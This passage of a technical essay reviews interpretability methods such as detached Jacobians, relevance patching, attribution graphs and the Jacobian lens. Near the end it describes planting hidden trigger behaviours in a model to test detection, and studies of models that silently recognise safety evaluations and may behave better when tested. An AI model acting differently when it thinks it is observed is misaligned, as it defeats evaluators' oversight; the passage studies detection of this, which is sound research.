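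In an attention head, the softmax weights are held constant, so the output is a fixed weighted sum of value vectors and depends linearly on the input. Freezing the weights removes every effect that a change in the input has through the queries and keys. In the earlier example with tokens 0, 10 and −10, raising the first token from 0 to 1 changes the head's output at that position by about 10. The frozen head gives a change of 0.33 and the true differential gives 67, so neither is useful for this step.

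With all these terms frozen and no biases, the model's final vector is

y = J₁⁺x₁ + J₂⁺x₂ + …

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and Jᵢ⁺ is the part of the detached Jacobian that acts on it. In Llama 3.2 3B, each of these matrices has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns.

Golden tested the identity on six model families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The largest model was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. The relative error was about 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers and 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers. The published version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), reports errors below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit numbers, for models with up to 14 billion weights. The ordinary Jacobian gave outputs far from the correct ones.

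The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, so it is just rounding. The identity follows from algebra and would also hold for a model of the same design with random weights. The experiment therefore confirms that the code froze the right terms, but it does not measure how linear a trained model is.

### The right value with the wrong slope

Swish alone shows that a slope can reproduce a function's value exactly without matching its derivative. At x = 2, the detached slope is sigmoid(2) = 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives the function's exact value, 1.762, but the derivative is 1.091. At x = −2, the detached slope of 0.119 again gives the exact value, but it has the wrong sign for small changes because the derivative is −0.091.

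| Step in x | True change in Swish | Estimate from detached slope | Estimate from derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.1 | 0.1093 | 0.0881 | 0.1091 |
| −2 to −1.9 | −0.0088 | 0.0119 | −0.0091 |
| 2 to 0 | −1.76 | −1.76 | −2.18 |
| −2 to 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| 2 to −2 | −2.00 | −3.52 | −4.36 |

The detached slope is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point on the curve. It gives the exact change in output for a step to zero, while the derivative is accurate for very small steps. Both can be far off for other large steps, such as from 2 to −2.

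Golden acknowledges this limit in the first version, writing that the reconstruction holds at the input and "not in the local neighborhood", so the words "Locally Linear" in its title are rather misleading. The published version drops those words from the title and calls the mapping pointwise linear. Golden also sees no obvious need to explore the neighbourhood, since a language model only receives the embeddings of actual tokens. That is true of the input, but changing even one token is a large step that requires recomputing the matrices. Patching and steering also put hidden activations at points that may not arise from any token sequence.

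### Many matrices give the same output

Infinitely many matrices send any given nonzero vector to a given output. If Bx = 0, then J and J + B give the same result at x, however large the entries of B are. For an input with 3,072 entries, each row of the matrix has 3,072 numbers, and matching one entry of the output puts one condition on that row, which leaves 3,071 of the numbers free.

The choice of what to freeze determines which linear map results, and researchers could reasonably choose differently. For example, a simplified SwiGLU unit, Swish(a)·b, outputs 5.28 when a = 2 and b = 3.

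| Linear map | Coefficient of a | Coefficient of b | Output of the map at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze Swish(a), as Golden does | 0 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| Freeze sigmoid(a) and b | 2.64 | 0 | 5.28 |
| Average of these two | 1.32 | 0.88 | 5.28 |
| True gradient | 3.27 | 1.76 | 11.83 |

The first map attributes the whole output to b, the second attributes it all to a, and the third splits it equally. All three are exact, so we can't use exactness to determine which of them describes the mechanism. The gradient does not reproduce the output, but it is the only one of the four that correctly predicts how the output responds to small changes in both a and b.

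The same freedom affects how to interpret Golden's finding that the detached Jacobians have very low rank. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them squared, which equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. The leading singular vectors were also often interpretable. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", output directions matched words such as "most" and "first", while input directions matched "bridge" and "Marin", along with some unrelated words.

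A matrix that contains no information about the mechanism would show much the same pattern. For one input vector x and output y, the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² maps x exactly to y. It has a stable rank of 1, its output direction is the prediction, and its input direction is the token. Golden did not construct the detached Jacobian this way, so its low rank reflects something about the model, but readable directions are weak evidence of how the model reached its prediction. The number of directions in which the output can move near the input is the rank of the true differential, which includes the terms that Golden froze. The detached Jacobian's rank does not measure this, although Golden's term "local dimensionality" suggests that it does.

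Golden also used the matrices to steer model output. Mixing in the detached Jacobian from the phrase "The Golden Gate" made Qwen 3 8B continue "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge". Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices capture real meaning. However, Golden published only three examples, and any matrix whose outputs lie mostly in a "Golden Gate" direction might have had a similar effect.

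### Relevance patching

Freezing is better justified when the intervention is large. A frozen gate gives the exact effect of setting a unit's input to zero, and a frozen normalisation factor gives the exact effect of rotating an activation without changing its length. A detached slope may therefore predict a patch's effect better than the gradient does.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in the attribution patching formula with another vector. They compute this vector with an ordinary backward pass, but freeze the normalisation factors and the gates of the activation functions. Where the model multiplies two activations together, as SwiGLU does, they halve the gradient, which gives the equal split in the table above. These rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing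 a network's output among its inputs. Relevance patching takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

They compared both methods with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs for the indirect object task. Each cell below gives two correlations with the measured effects, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
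|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Relevance patching did better in 23 of 24 comparisons across all eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small. This is good evidence that another map can predict real interventions better than the differential does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also describe a rule for freezing attention, but they did not use it in these experiments, so the results are not evidence for freezing attention.

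The correlations would be the same if every estimate were doubled, and a few large errors can lower them sharply. In GPT-2 small, the gradient's estimates are especially poor in the first MLP layer, and errors there could lower the correlation even if the estimates elsewhere are reasonable. The largest model, Qwen2-7B, had the weakest results, and the patching comparison covered only one task.

### Halving products and softening attention

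Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) go further in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, changing the derivative of attention without removing it. They object that completely freezing attention discards information that may be crucial. Their method, GIM, freezes normalisation factors, halves gradients at products and softens the softmax during the backward pass.

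They justify the halving with a query and a key that both depend on the same input X. If the query is 4X and the key is 5X, their product is 180 at X = 3. Setting X to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts a fall of 360 because it counts the full effect of X twice, once through the query and once through the key. Halving the prediction gives the right answer, but only because X goes all the way to zero. Lowering X from 3 to 2 reduces the product by 100, while the gradient predicts 120 and the halved gradient predicts 60. Edin and colleagues call the correction an oversimplification because a component may also contribute much more to the query than to the key.

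The change to the softmax deals with redundancy. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. Lowering one token's score moves attention to the other, so the output stays the same and the gradient with respect to either score is zero. Lowering both scores would shift attention to other tokens and change the output. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They prove that the gradient with respect to token j's score is

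sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where sₖ is the proportion of attention on token k and gₖ is the gradient of the output with respect to that proportion. If all the tokens that receive much attention have the same g, the terms cancel.

GIM divides the attention scores by 2 before recomputing the softmax for the backward pass. This changes proportions of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1% to about 46.7%, 46.7% and 6.6%. The third token now counts for more, so the gradient no longer almost vanishes. In cases that Edin and colleagues had identified as self-repair, the modified gradient matched the effect of removing the two largest scores together better than the ordinary gradient did. GIM is meant to estimate joint effects, and they acknowledge that it should not be used to find the effect of changing one score alone.

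On the MIB circuit benchmark, GIM averaged a CPR of 2.13 across 11 model-task combinations, compared with 1.56 for the better version of EAP-IG and 0.93 for edge attribution patching. On CMD, which measures how closely a circuit matches the full model, GIM did about as well as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM leads on CPR because it distinguishes components that support the right answer from those that work against it.

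Freezing normalisation and halving products seem to matter more than softening the softmax. In one test, Edin and colleagues used GIM to rank the words of a question for Llama-3.2 1B and measured how far the model's prediction fell without the top-ranked words. The score was 0.69 for full GIM, 0.36 without frozen normalisation, 0.45 without halving and 0.68 without the softened softmax. Freezing normalisation and halving products make a slope exact for certain large steps, and removing words is a large change to the input.

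### Attribution graphs

Freezing also lets researchers trace a computation through a model in linear steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this in *Circuit Tracing* for an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates the outputs of a model's MLP layers. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive on any one prompt and often correspond to recognisable concepts. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

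For a given prompt, they build what they call a local replacement model.

1. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features.
2. Add the difference between the real and the imitated MLP outputs as constants.
3. Freeze the attention proportions and the normalisation factors at their values on the prompt.

A feature now affects later features only through fixed linear paths. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is aₛwₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the derivative of t's input with respect to aₛ, with everything in step 3 held constant. These strengths, plus those from token embeddings and the constants in step 2, add up exactly to t's input. The only nonlinearity left is in the features, which stay at zero until their input passes a threshold.

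The resulting attribution graph has features as its nodes and these strengths as its edges. In the graph for "36+59=", one path computes the last digit, 5, while others estimate the rough size of the sum. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other groups have replicated and extended this kind of work.

The local replacement model reproduces the original output exactly, again by construction, because step 2 cancels the transcoder's errors. Without steps 2 and 3, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model led to the same most likely token as the original model on only half of a set of test prompts, chosen to leave out the easiest predictions. Ameisen and colleagues say that matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms, so they tested the graphs by intervening on the original model.

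In the addition example, 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the last digit of "36" changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98. This is consistent with a separate path for the last digit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the features for the 9 in "59" should then have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly showed which path mattered but did not fully predict the result.

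They also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. They also applied the same disturbance to the original model and to the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The errors were worse in the size of the changes than in their direction, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors are the cause.

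These tests are easier to pass than they look, because the researchers also froze attention in the original model. One feature's direct effect on another then follows the same fixed paths as in the graph, so a test is almost certain to confirm it. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the informative test is whether the effects continue as predicted through further features. Even that test doesn't show what happens when a disturbance changes where the model attends.

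### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the attention head attended to the source token. Separating these two questions is often useful, and Elhage and colleagues had already done so in small attention-only models. But the omission is a serious problem when the answer depends mainly on which token the head attends to. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows a direct connection from the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the important step of finding the word that followed "Aunt" last time. For a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the letter B being copied from the list of options, but not how the model identified the right option. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this omission made their graphs "essentially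 useless".

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added the missing part, an explanation of attention scores. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, each a linear function of the residual stream at its own position. If both streams are written as sums of features, the score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of features. In the "Aunt Sally" example, important heads respond to features for names of aunts and uncles at the "Sally" token. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

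The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so Kamath and colleagues use features from sparse autoencoders at every layer and connect only neighbouring layers. As a result, attributions through the MLP layers again rely on gradients of a nonlinear function and may hold only very close to the prompt. The method also explains only the scores that enter the softmax, not the final proportions, which depend on competition between all the tokens.

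Kamath and colleagues let attention respond to the intervention in their tests. When they removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of selected heads, Haiku stopped answering "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. This required changing 3% to 10% of all the model's heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that later heads normally take over when earlier ones stop attending to the right token. If so, a test that holds attention constant can make a few heads look more important than they are when the model runs normally.

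## Averaged Jacobians as a reading of language models

A detached Jacobian or an attribution graph describes only one prompt. Other methods average ordinary Jacobians over many inputs and use the result as a fixed map. Hernandez and colleagues did this in 2023 for individual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. Their map for that relation takes a language model's representation of "Miles Davis" and gives "trumpet". According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the mean Jacobian over a handful of examples was a good approximation of the model's own mapping from subject to answer.

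Such a map is built from examples of one kind of question, so the examples' Jacobians may well be similar. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic dropped that restriction. Their Jacobian lens averages Jacobians over ordinary text on any subject and uses the result to turn an activation into a ranked list of words.

### From an activation to a list of words

The procedure for one layer ℓ is as follows.

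1. Run the model on a prompt. Take the Jacobian of the final residual stream at position t′ with respect to the stream at layer ℓ and position t, where t′ is either t or a later position.
2. Average these Jacobians over all such pairs of positions and over a thousand prompts that resemble the model's training text. This gives one square matrix, J.
3. To read an activation h from layer ℓ, multiply it by J, then apply the model's own last steps, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W, which turns a final activation into a score for every token.
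4. Sort the tokens by score.

The readout is therefore

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Each row of WJ belongs to one token and is called that token's lens vector. A token's score is roughly the dot product of its lens vector with h, apart from a factor shared by all tokens. The averaging in step 2 is meant to separate the model's general tendency to say a word from the role the word plays in one prompt.

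Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) report in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that computing the averaged Jacobian takes, for each prompt, one forward pass and as many backward passes as the activation has entries. This computation is done only once per model, and reading an activation then takes a single matrix product.

Two older methods have the same form. The logit lens, introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020, leaves out J and applies the model's last steps directly to h. This treats the remaining layers as if they changed nothing, which is reasonable near the end of the model and less reasonable earlier on. The tuned lens trains one affine map per layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction.

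The difference matters when a model computes something on the way to its answer. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" at first, "nine" at later layers, "seven" later still, and the rest of "crookedly" in the last few layers. Training a map to predict the final output favours a map that turns "nine" directly into whatever comes next. Gurnee and colleagues report that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead in this way, and they found it less useful than the logit lens for inspecting intermediate steps. They also concede that the logit lens shows much of what their own lens does, though less reliably.

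### Small steps and whole activations

For a small step δ, the mean first-order estimate of the change in a token's score is exactly the dot product of δ with the mean gradient, so averaging preserves this property of the differential. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that a token's lens vector therefore points in the direction that raises the token's average score fastest for a small step, if the nonlinear part of the final normalisation is ignored. This holds only for the average. If a step raises the score by 3 in one context and lowers it by 1 in another, the mean change is 1, and the lens vector does not show that the score fell in the second context.

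Reading an activation differs because it multiplies J by the whole of h, which amounts to a large step from zero to h. In a fixed context, the exact change in the final activation over this step is the average Jacobian along the straight line from zero to h, multiplied by h. This follows from the same argument that makes Integrated Gradients complete. The lens instead averages Jacobians over other activations in other contexts, and the theorem about differentials does not imply that the two averages agree. The lens also omits the constant term, which is the final activation when h is zero.

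Suppose an activation is a single number h that follows a standard normal distribution, and the scores of two tokens are h³ and 2h. The average slopes are 3 and 2, so the lens ranks the first token higher whenever h is positive. This ranking is correct at h = 2, where the true scores are 8 and 4, but wrong at h = 0.5, where they are 0.125 and 1.

Even using the Jacobian at h would not justify multiplying it by h. Suppose one layer remains and the final activation is h + g(norm(h)), where g is what the layer computes. Because norm(h) does not depend on the length of h, the Jacobian times h is just h, and the readout is the same as the logit lens's whatever the layer does. At that depth, any difference between the Jacobian lens and the logit lens must come from Jacobians taken at other activations.

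Gurnee and colleagues use the lens to list the concepts an activation disposes the model to talk about, not to predict the model's output on a particular prompt. The best evidence on whether the list is right comes from experiments that change activations along lens vectors and observe what the model does.

### Swapping soccer for rugby

In the main experiment, Sonnet 4.5 thinks of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. Just before the answer, the lens shows "Soccer", and the model answers "Soccer". Gurnee and colleagues then exchange two concepts within the activation. Let v and w be the lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby". They find the numbers a and b for which av + bw comes closest to h, and swap them:

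new h = h + (b − a)(v − w)

The rest of h stays the same. After this change at every token position, the model answers "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, all replacements came from outside the model's ten most likely answers, and the swap moved them into the top five in 88% of trials.

A second version tests whether any other direction that represents the concept would work as well. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model's reply to a prompt such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each resulting concept vector into two parts, the best combination of 16 lens vectors and the remainder.

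| Vectors used for the swap | Replacement reaches the top five |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
| Part of the concept vector made of lens vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The part made of lens vectors accounted for only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance. The rest of the vector had little effect, and that effect fell to zero when Gurnee and colleagues also held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in every layer. The small effect must therefore have come from later layers that restored the concept to the lens directions.

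The comparison favours the lens part in one respect, because Gurnee and colleagues gave all the changes the same length. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so this magnified the lens part almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The result is therefore about effect per unit of length, and the two parts might compare differently at their natural sizes. This concern is partly answered by a related experiment, in which Gurnee and colleagues injected a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

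Judging lens vectors by the model's output is also somewhat circular, because they are defined as raising the scores of words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some relationship is expected by construction. But the definition covers only tiny steps averaged over many contexts, and these swaps are large changes in particular contexts, so an 88% success rate was far from guaranteed.

Experiments with other outcomes are more informative. Removing the ten strongest lens directions over a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely fell. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections about honesty when interrupted. Its dishonesty score on tasks without interruptions fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens vectors of 176 words related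 to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. On a second test of deception, the same kind of removal reversed less of the improvement and also made the original model worse.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, calls the swaps of intermediate concepts the most convincing evidence. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model may first work out "France". In Sonnet's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked better than swapping the answer. If swapping "France" changed the capital directly, just because its lens vector resembles that of "Paris", then swapping "Paris" should work at least as well. The reviewer's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B was less clear, since the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

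### The first third of the model

In roughly the first third of Sonnet's layers, the lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues find readable content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. After that, the readout becomes a prediction of the next token.

They allow that early activations may contain no concepts the model could put into words, or that the lens may fail to find them. To look for a change without relying on the lens, they replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They varied the proportions and measured where each layer's activation lay on the line between the two pure cases. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it stayed near one country, then jumped to the other.

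So something does change in the model at about that depth. The jump resembles those that Janiak and colleagues found between plateaus. It also suggests why the lens itself might fail, since a lens for an early layer has to represent all later computation, including this jump, with one linear map. The experiment does not show that the early activations lack readable concepts, and altered versions of the lens have since extracted more from them.

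### The lens as a least-squares map

Yan and colleagues use Stein's identity, which assumes Gaussian inputs, to argue that the lens approximates the best linear prediction of the model's future final activations. They separate two errors, the part of the function that no linear map can fit and the gap between the least-squares matrix and the average Jacobian. On Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller at layers closer to the output. They offer this as an explanation for why the early layers are unreadable.

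This trend is weak support, because almost any account predicts it. With fewer layers left, the final activation is closer to the current one, and most linear maps from the residual stream will fit better. Yan and colleagues also combine the errors in a questionable way, adding the squared prediction error to the squared size of the difference between the two matrices even though these quantities have different units. To find how much the difference between the matrices adds to the prediction error, one has to weight it by the covariance of the activations.

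A more basic difficulty is that the final activation depends on many positions, while the lens uses the derivative with respect to one. Suppose the final activation is h₁ + 2h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are standard normal activations at two positions, with correlation 0.5. The derivative with respect to h₁ is always 1, but the least-squares slope for predicting the final activation from h₁ alone is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, because h₁ is correlated with h₂. The two slopes differ even though the function is linear and the activations are Gaussian. Stein's identity equates the average derivative with the least-squares slope only when the regression includes both positions.

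The Jacobian lens seems to be useful because a derivative measures only the effects of changing the activation itself, while a regression picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept, including later results of the same computation. If the lens were close to a least-squares map, it would probably skip ahead to those later results, much as the tuned lens does.

Yan and colleagues also tried to improve the lens. They defined the "energy" of each Jacobian as its squared size and found that a small share of position pairs held most of the energy. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a near neighbour, and others involved a few positions that influenced, or responded to, many positions. They rebuilt the lens from selected pairs and counted how often a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens across layers and positions.

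| Position pairs used | Average over six tasks | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Top 50% by energy | 18.6 | 15.6 |
| Top 20% | 22.1 | 16.4 |
| Top 10% | 22.0 | 15.8 |
| Top 1% | 16.5 | 13.3 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| All except same position | 15.0 | 16.8 |

Keeping only the top 10% to 20% of pairs helped on average, though not on multi-step reasoning, the task closest to Gurnee and colleagues' experiments. Yan and colleagues take the improvement to confirm their theory. But Stein's identity concerns the average over the whole distribution. Discarding 80% of the pairs according to their energy produces a different matrix, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be closer to the least-squares one. The better readouts are useful in practice, but they are no stronger evidence for the theory than for the view that least-squares accuracy is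 not what makes a lens good.

### Directions that survive averaging

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reject the Gaussian assumption. Earlier work on transformers found heavy tails and a few activation entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Heavy tails can make the least-squares slope differ considerably from the average derivative, as the Laplace example showed for x³. They also object that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians being averaged. For instance, if a layer rotates vectors 90° to the left in half of all contexts and 90° to the right in the others, every Jacobian preserves length but the average is zero. They show that in four open language models, the singular values of the mean Jacobian differ from those of the individual Jacobians.

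Their own account asks which directions keep a large effect after averaging. Take a direction v of length 1 and look at the response it causes in the final layer, at each later position and in each context. Three quantities describe these responses:

- the magnitude a, which is their average length
- the lag coherence, which is the fraction of that length left after averaging over later positions
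- the context coherence, which is the fraction of the remaining length left after averaging over contexts

The product of the three is exactly |Jv|. If a direction has magnitude 10 but its responses largely cancel between contexts, leaving a context coherence of 0.1, then |Jv| is at most 1. For a direction with magnitude 2 that has the same effect everywhere, |Jv| is 2. The lens therefore amplifies directions whose effects are large, last over many tokens and do not depend much on context. A token's lens vector is a mixture of these directions, weighted by how strongly each one's effect aligns with that token.

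The product formula holds for any collection of matrices, including those of a language model, so it isn't evidence about language models. The evidence comes from toy tasks in which Ostrow and colleagues could set the three quantities. A two-layer transformer learns to predict the next token in a sequence that occasionally reveals three hidden states, each moving around a ring. When the states differed in how long they persisted, the strongest directions of the lens matched them in the predicted order in every training run. When the states moved at different speeds, which lowers lag coherence, the order was right in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. The theory also predicted how persistent one state had to be to overtake another in this order, with an error of up to about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

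The third quantity, context coherence, matched the prediction less exactly. Ostrow and colleagues made the meaning of some tokens depend on the previous token. Context coherence should have been zero for a state that appeared inverted half the time, but in the transformer it was much higher, although the predicted order still held.

These predictions held up well, but Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only toy models. The account also fits several findings on Claude. One is that lens vectors explain less than 10% of the variance of activations, but this is a weak test, since Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by averaging can explain any share of the variance. A better test is that the lens shows "orange" and "lemon" when Sonnet concentrates on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. This fits the account because a topic that persists over many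 tokens should have high lag coherence.

Still, this theory describes the effect of small pushes along a direction. To explain why multiplying J by a whole activation reveals its contents, it must also assume that the model stores a concept along much the same direction that later layers respond to when they produce the word. If so, the dot product of h with the lens vector measures how much of the concept h contains, whether or not Jh predicts the final activation. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* gives a reason to expect this. If many parts of a model write the concept "basketball" and many others use it, a shared direction saves each part from handling several versions. This seems the most plausible explanation at present. It also implies that the lens will miss concepts that the model stores in one format and puts into words in another, and that related concepts with overlapping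 lens vectors will produce false positives.

### How much the result depends on the recipe

If the lens worked because J was an accurate derivative, changing the derivative should make the lens work less well. Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results held up when they froze the attention patterns while computing the Jacobians, restricted the average to the current position, and varied the number of contexts. The reviewer interprets these tests slightly differently. Versions restricted to a single position scored only a little better than the logit lens, so the reviewer concludes that most of the numerical gain came from effects on later tokens.

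According to the review, ten prompts are almost as good as a thousand, and even one gives respectable results. Averaging may still matter, since one prompt provides many positions. The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B used 25 prompts of 128 tokens each and reproduced several of the experiments. It also found something new: Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared on ambiguous sentences. The reviewer, who had seen an advance draft of Gurnee and colleagues' paper, describes this finding as preliminary.

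Results on small models conflict. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online course, reports that the lens gave better readouts than the logit lens on all six sets of tests in a model with 0.8 billion weights. For "La saison après l'été est l'" ("The season after summer is"), it ranked "season" and "summer" first or second at some middle layers, while the logit lens ranked them near or below 1,000th. The chapter did not repeat any of the interventions. The post *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2. GPT-2 is far smaller and older than Sonnet, so the failure is weak evidence about large models, but it is a reason to test the lens on each new model before relying on it.

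Two variants replace the true derivative and reportedly give better readouts. *R-Lens* changes only the backward pass, using the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, as relevance patching does. It reports clearer readouts in early layers, with fewer irrelevant words and some relevant concepts that the original lens misses. *U-Space* (2026) notes that the published versions of R-Lens and the original lens use the same data and differ only in the backward pass. If the clearer readouts are correct, some of the noise in the original lens's early-layer readouts comes from the method rather than the model.

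Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens makes the same change and also addresses the problem of averaging over unlike contexts. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and sums the eight averages with weights that can be negative. It chooses the weights using questions with a known intermediate step, favouring clusters whose readouts include that step. For example, the intermediate step in "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" is "heart".

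The clusters are used only to build the lens, which is still one matrix per layer and so doesn't adapt to the activation being read. With negative weights, the lens is no longer an average of derivatives. Because it is built using labelled answers, good performance on similar questions is partly a result of training.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested both lenses by giving Qwen3.5-4B hidden behaviours, such as mentioning whales whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. They computed how the model's weights had changed, extracted the main directions of the change and translated these into words with each lens. A good lens should rank a word for the hidden behaviour near the top. For the whale behaviour, the highest such word was 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the Jacobian lens and 1st with the J++-lens.

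The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings and ranked a suitable word in the top ten in 11 of them. The Jacobian lens improved the median rank across layers in 10 settings but seldom improved the combined rank, because it also raised the ranks of the same unrelated words in many layers. In one setting, a control model without the hidden behaviour gave equally high ranks, so the success there was not specific to that behaviour. When Petrowitsch and colleagues translated differences in activations instead of differences in weights, both lenses had mixed results.

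These tests are somewhat closer to the proper use of a derivative, because they translate a change in an activation rather than a whole activation. Even so, the original lens had no consistent advantage over the logit lens, and the version that did was furthest from a plain average of Jacobians.

### Detecting a recognition that the model does not mention

Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests of Claude, although Claude had not said it suspected a test. A reliable signal of this kind would help evaluators a great deal, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Its reliability is difficult to check because nobody knows on which prompts a model silently recognised a test.

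In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to supply the missing labels. Their version of Qwen3.5-27B puts a § sign in its answer when it recognises an evaluation, but mostly doesn't mention this in its reasoning. The sign depends on what the model believes about its situation, since it appeared in less than 1% of answers on every test set they tried when a system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation.

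They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded just before the model started to reason. For the Jacobian lens, they added up the probabilities that the readout gave to lists of words about evaluation, deployment and unrelated matters, and combined these sums in 22 ways. They compared the lens with ten linear probes and with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The scores measure how well each method separates answers with the sign from answers without it, and 0.5 again means guessing.

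| Test set | Best lens readout | Lens readout named after Anthropic | Best probe | Best oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The best lens readout had the highest median of all the methods, 0.717, but this is probably too optimistic because the readout was chosen from 22 after seeing the results. The readout named after Anthropic scored close to chance on three of the four sets. The BBH scores are hard to interpret because prompts in that set begin with "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the sign with a score of 0.973. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable.

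The test may understate how well the lens works in normal use. Donnelly and colleagues computed the lens on the original Qwen model and applied it to the retrained one, whose later layers may use the same directions differently. The sign is a learned habit that mostly follows cues typical of exam questions, such as multiple-choice formats, so the model may produce it without a concept like "fake" becoming active. The lens can also only show concepts that fit into one token, as Gurnee and colleagues and *Understanding AI from the Inside* both point out. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two words that the reader has to put together.

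Some of these problems may be solvable, for example by computing the lens on the retrained model itself. For now, the results fit the review's advice to use the lens to suggest hypotheses and other methods to check them. An unexpected "fictional" in a readout is a good reason to look more closely at a transcript. But on these four test sets, the lens had too many misses and false alarms to be used to decide for every prompt whether the model recognised a test.

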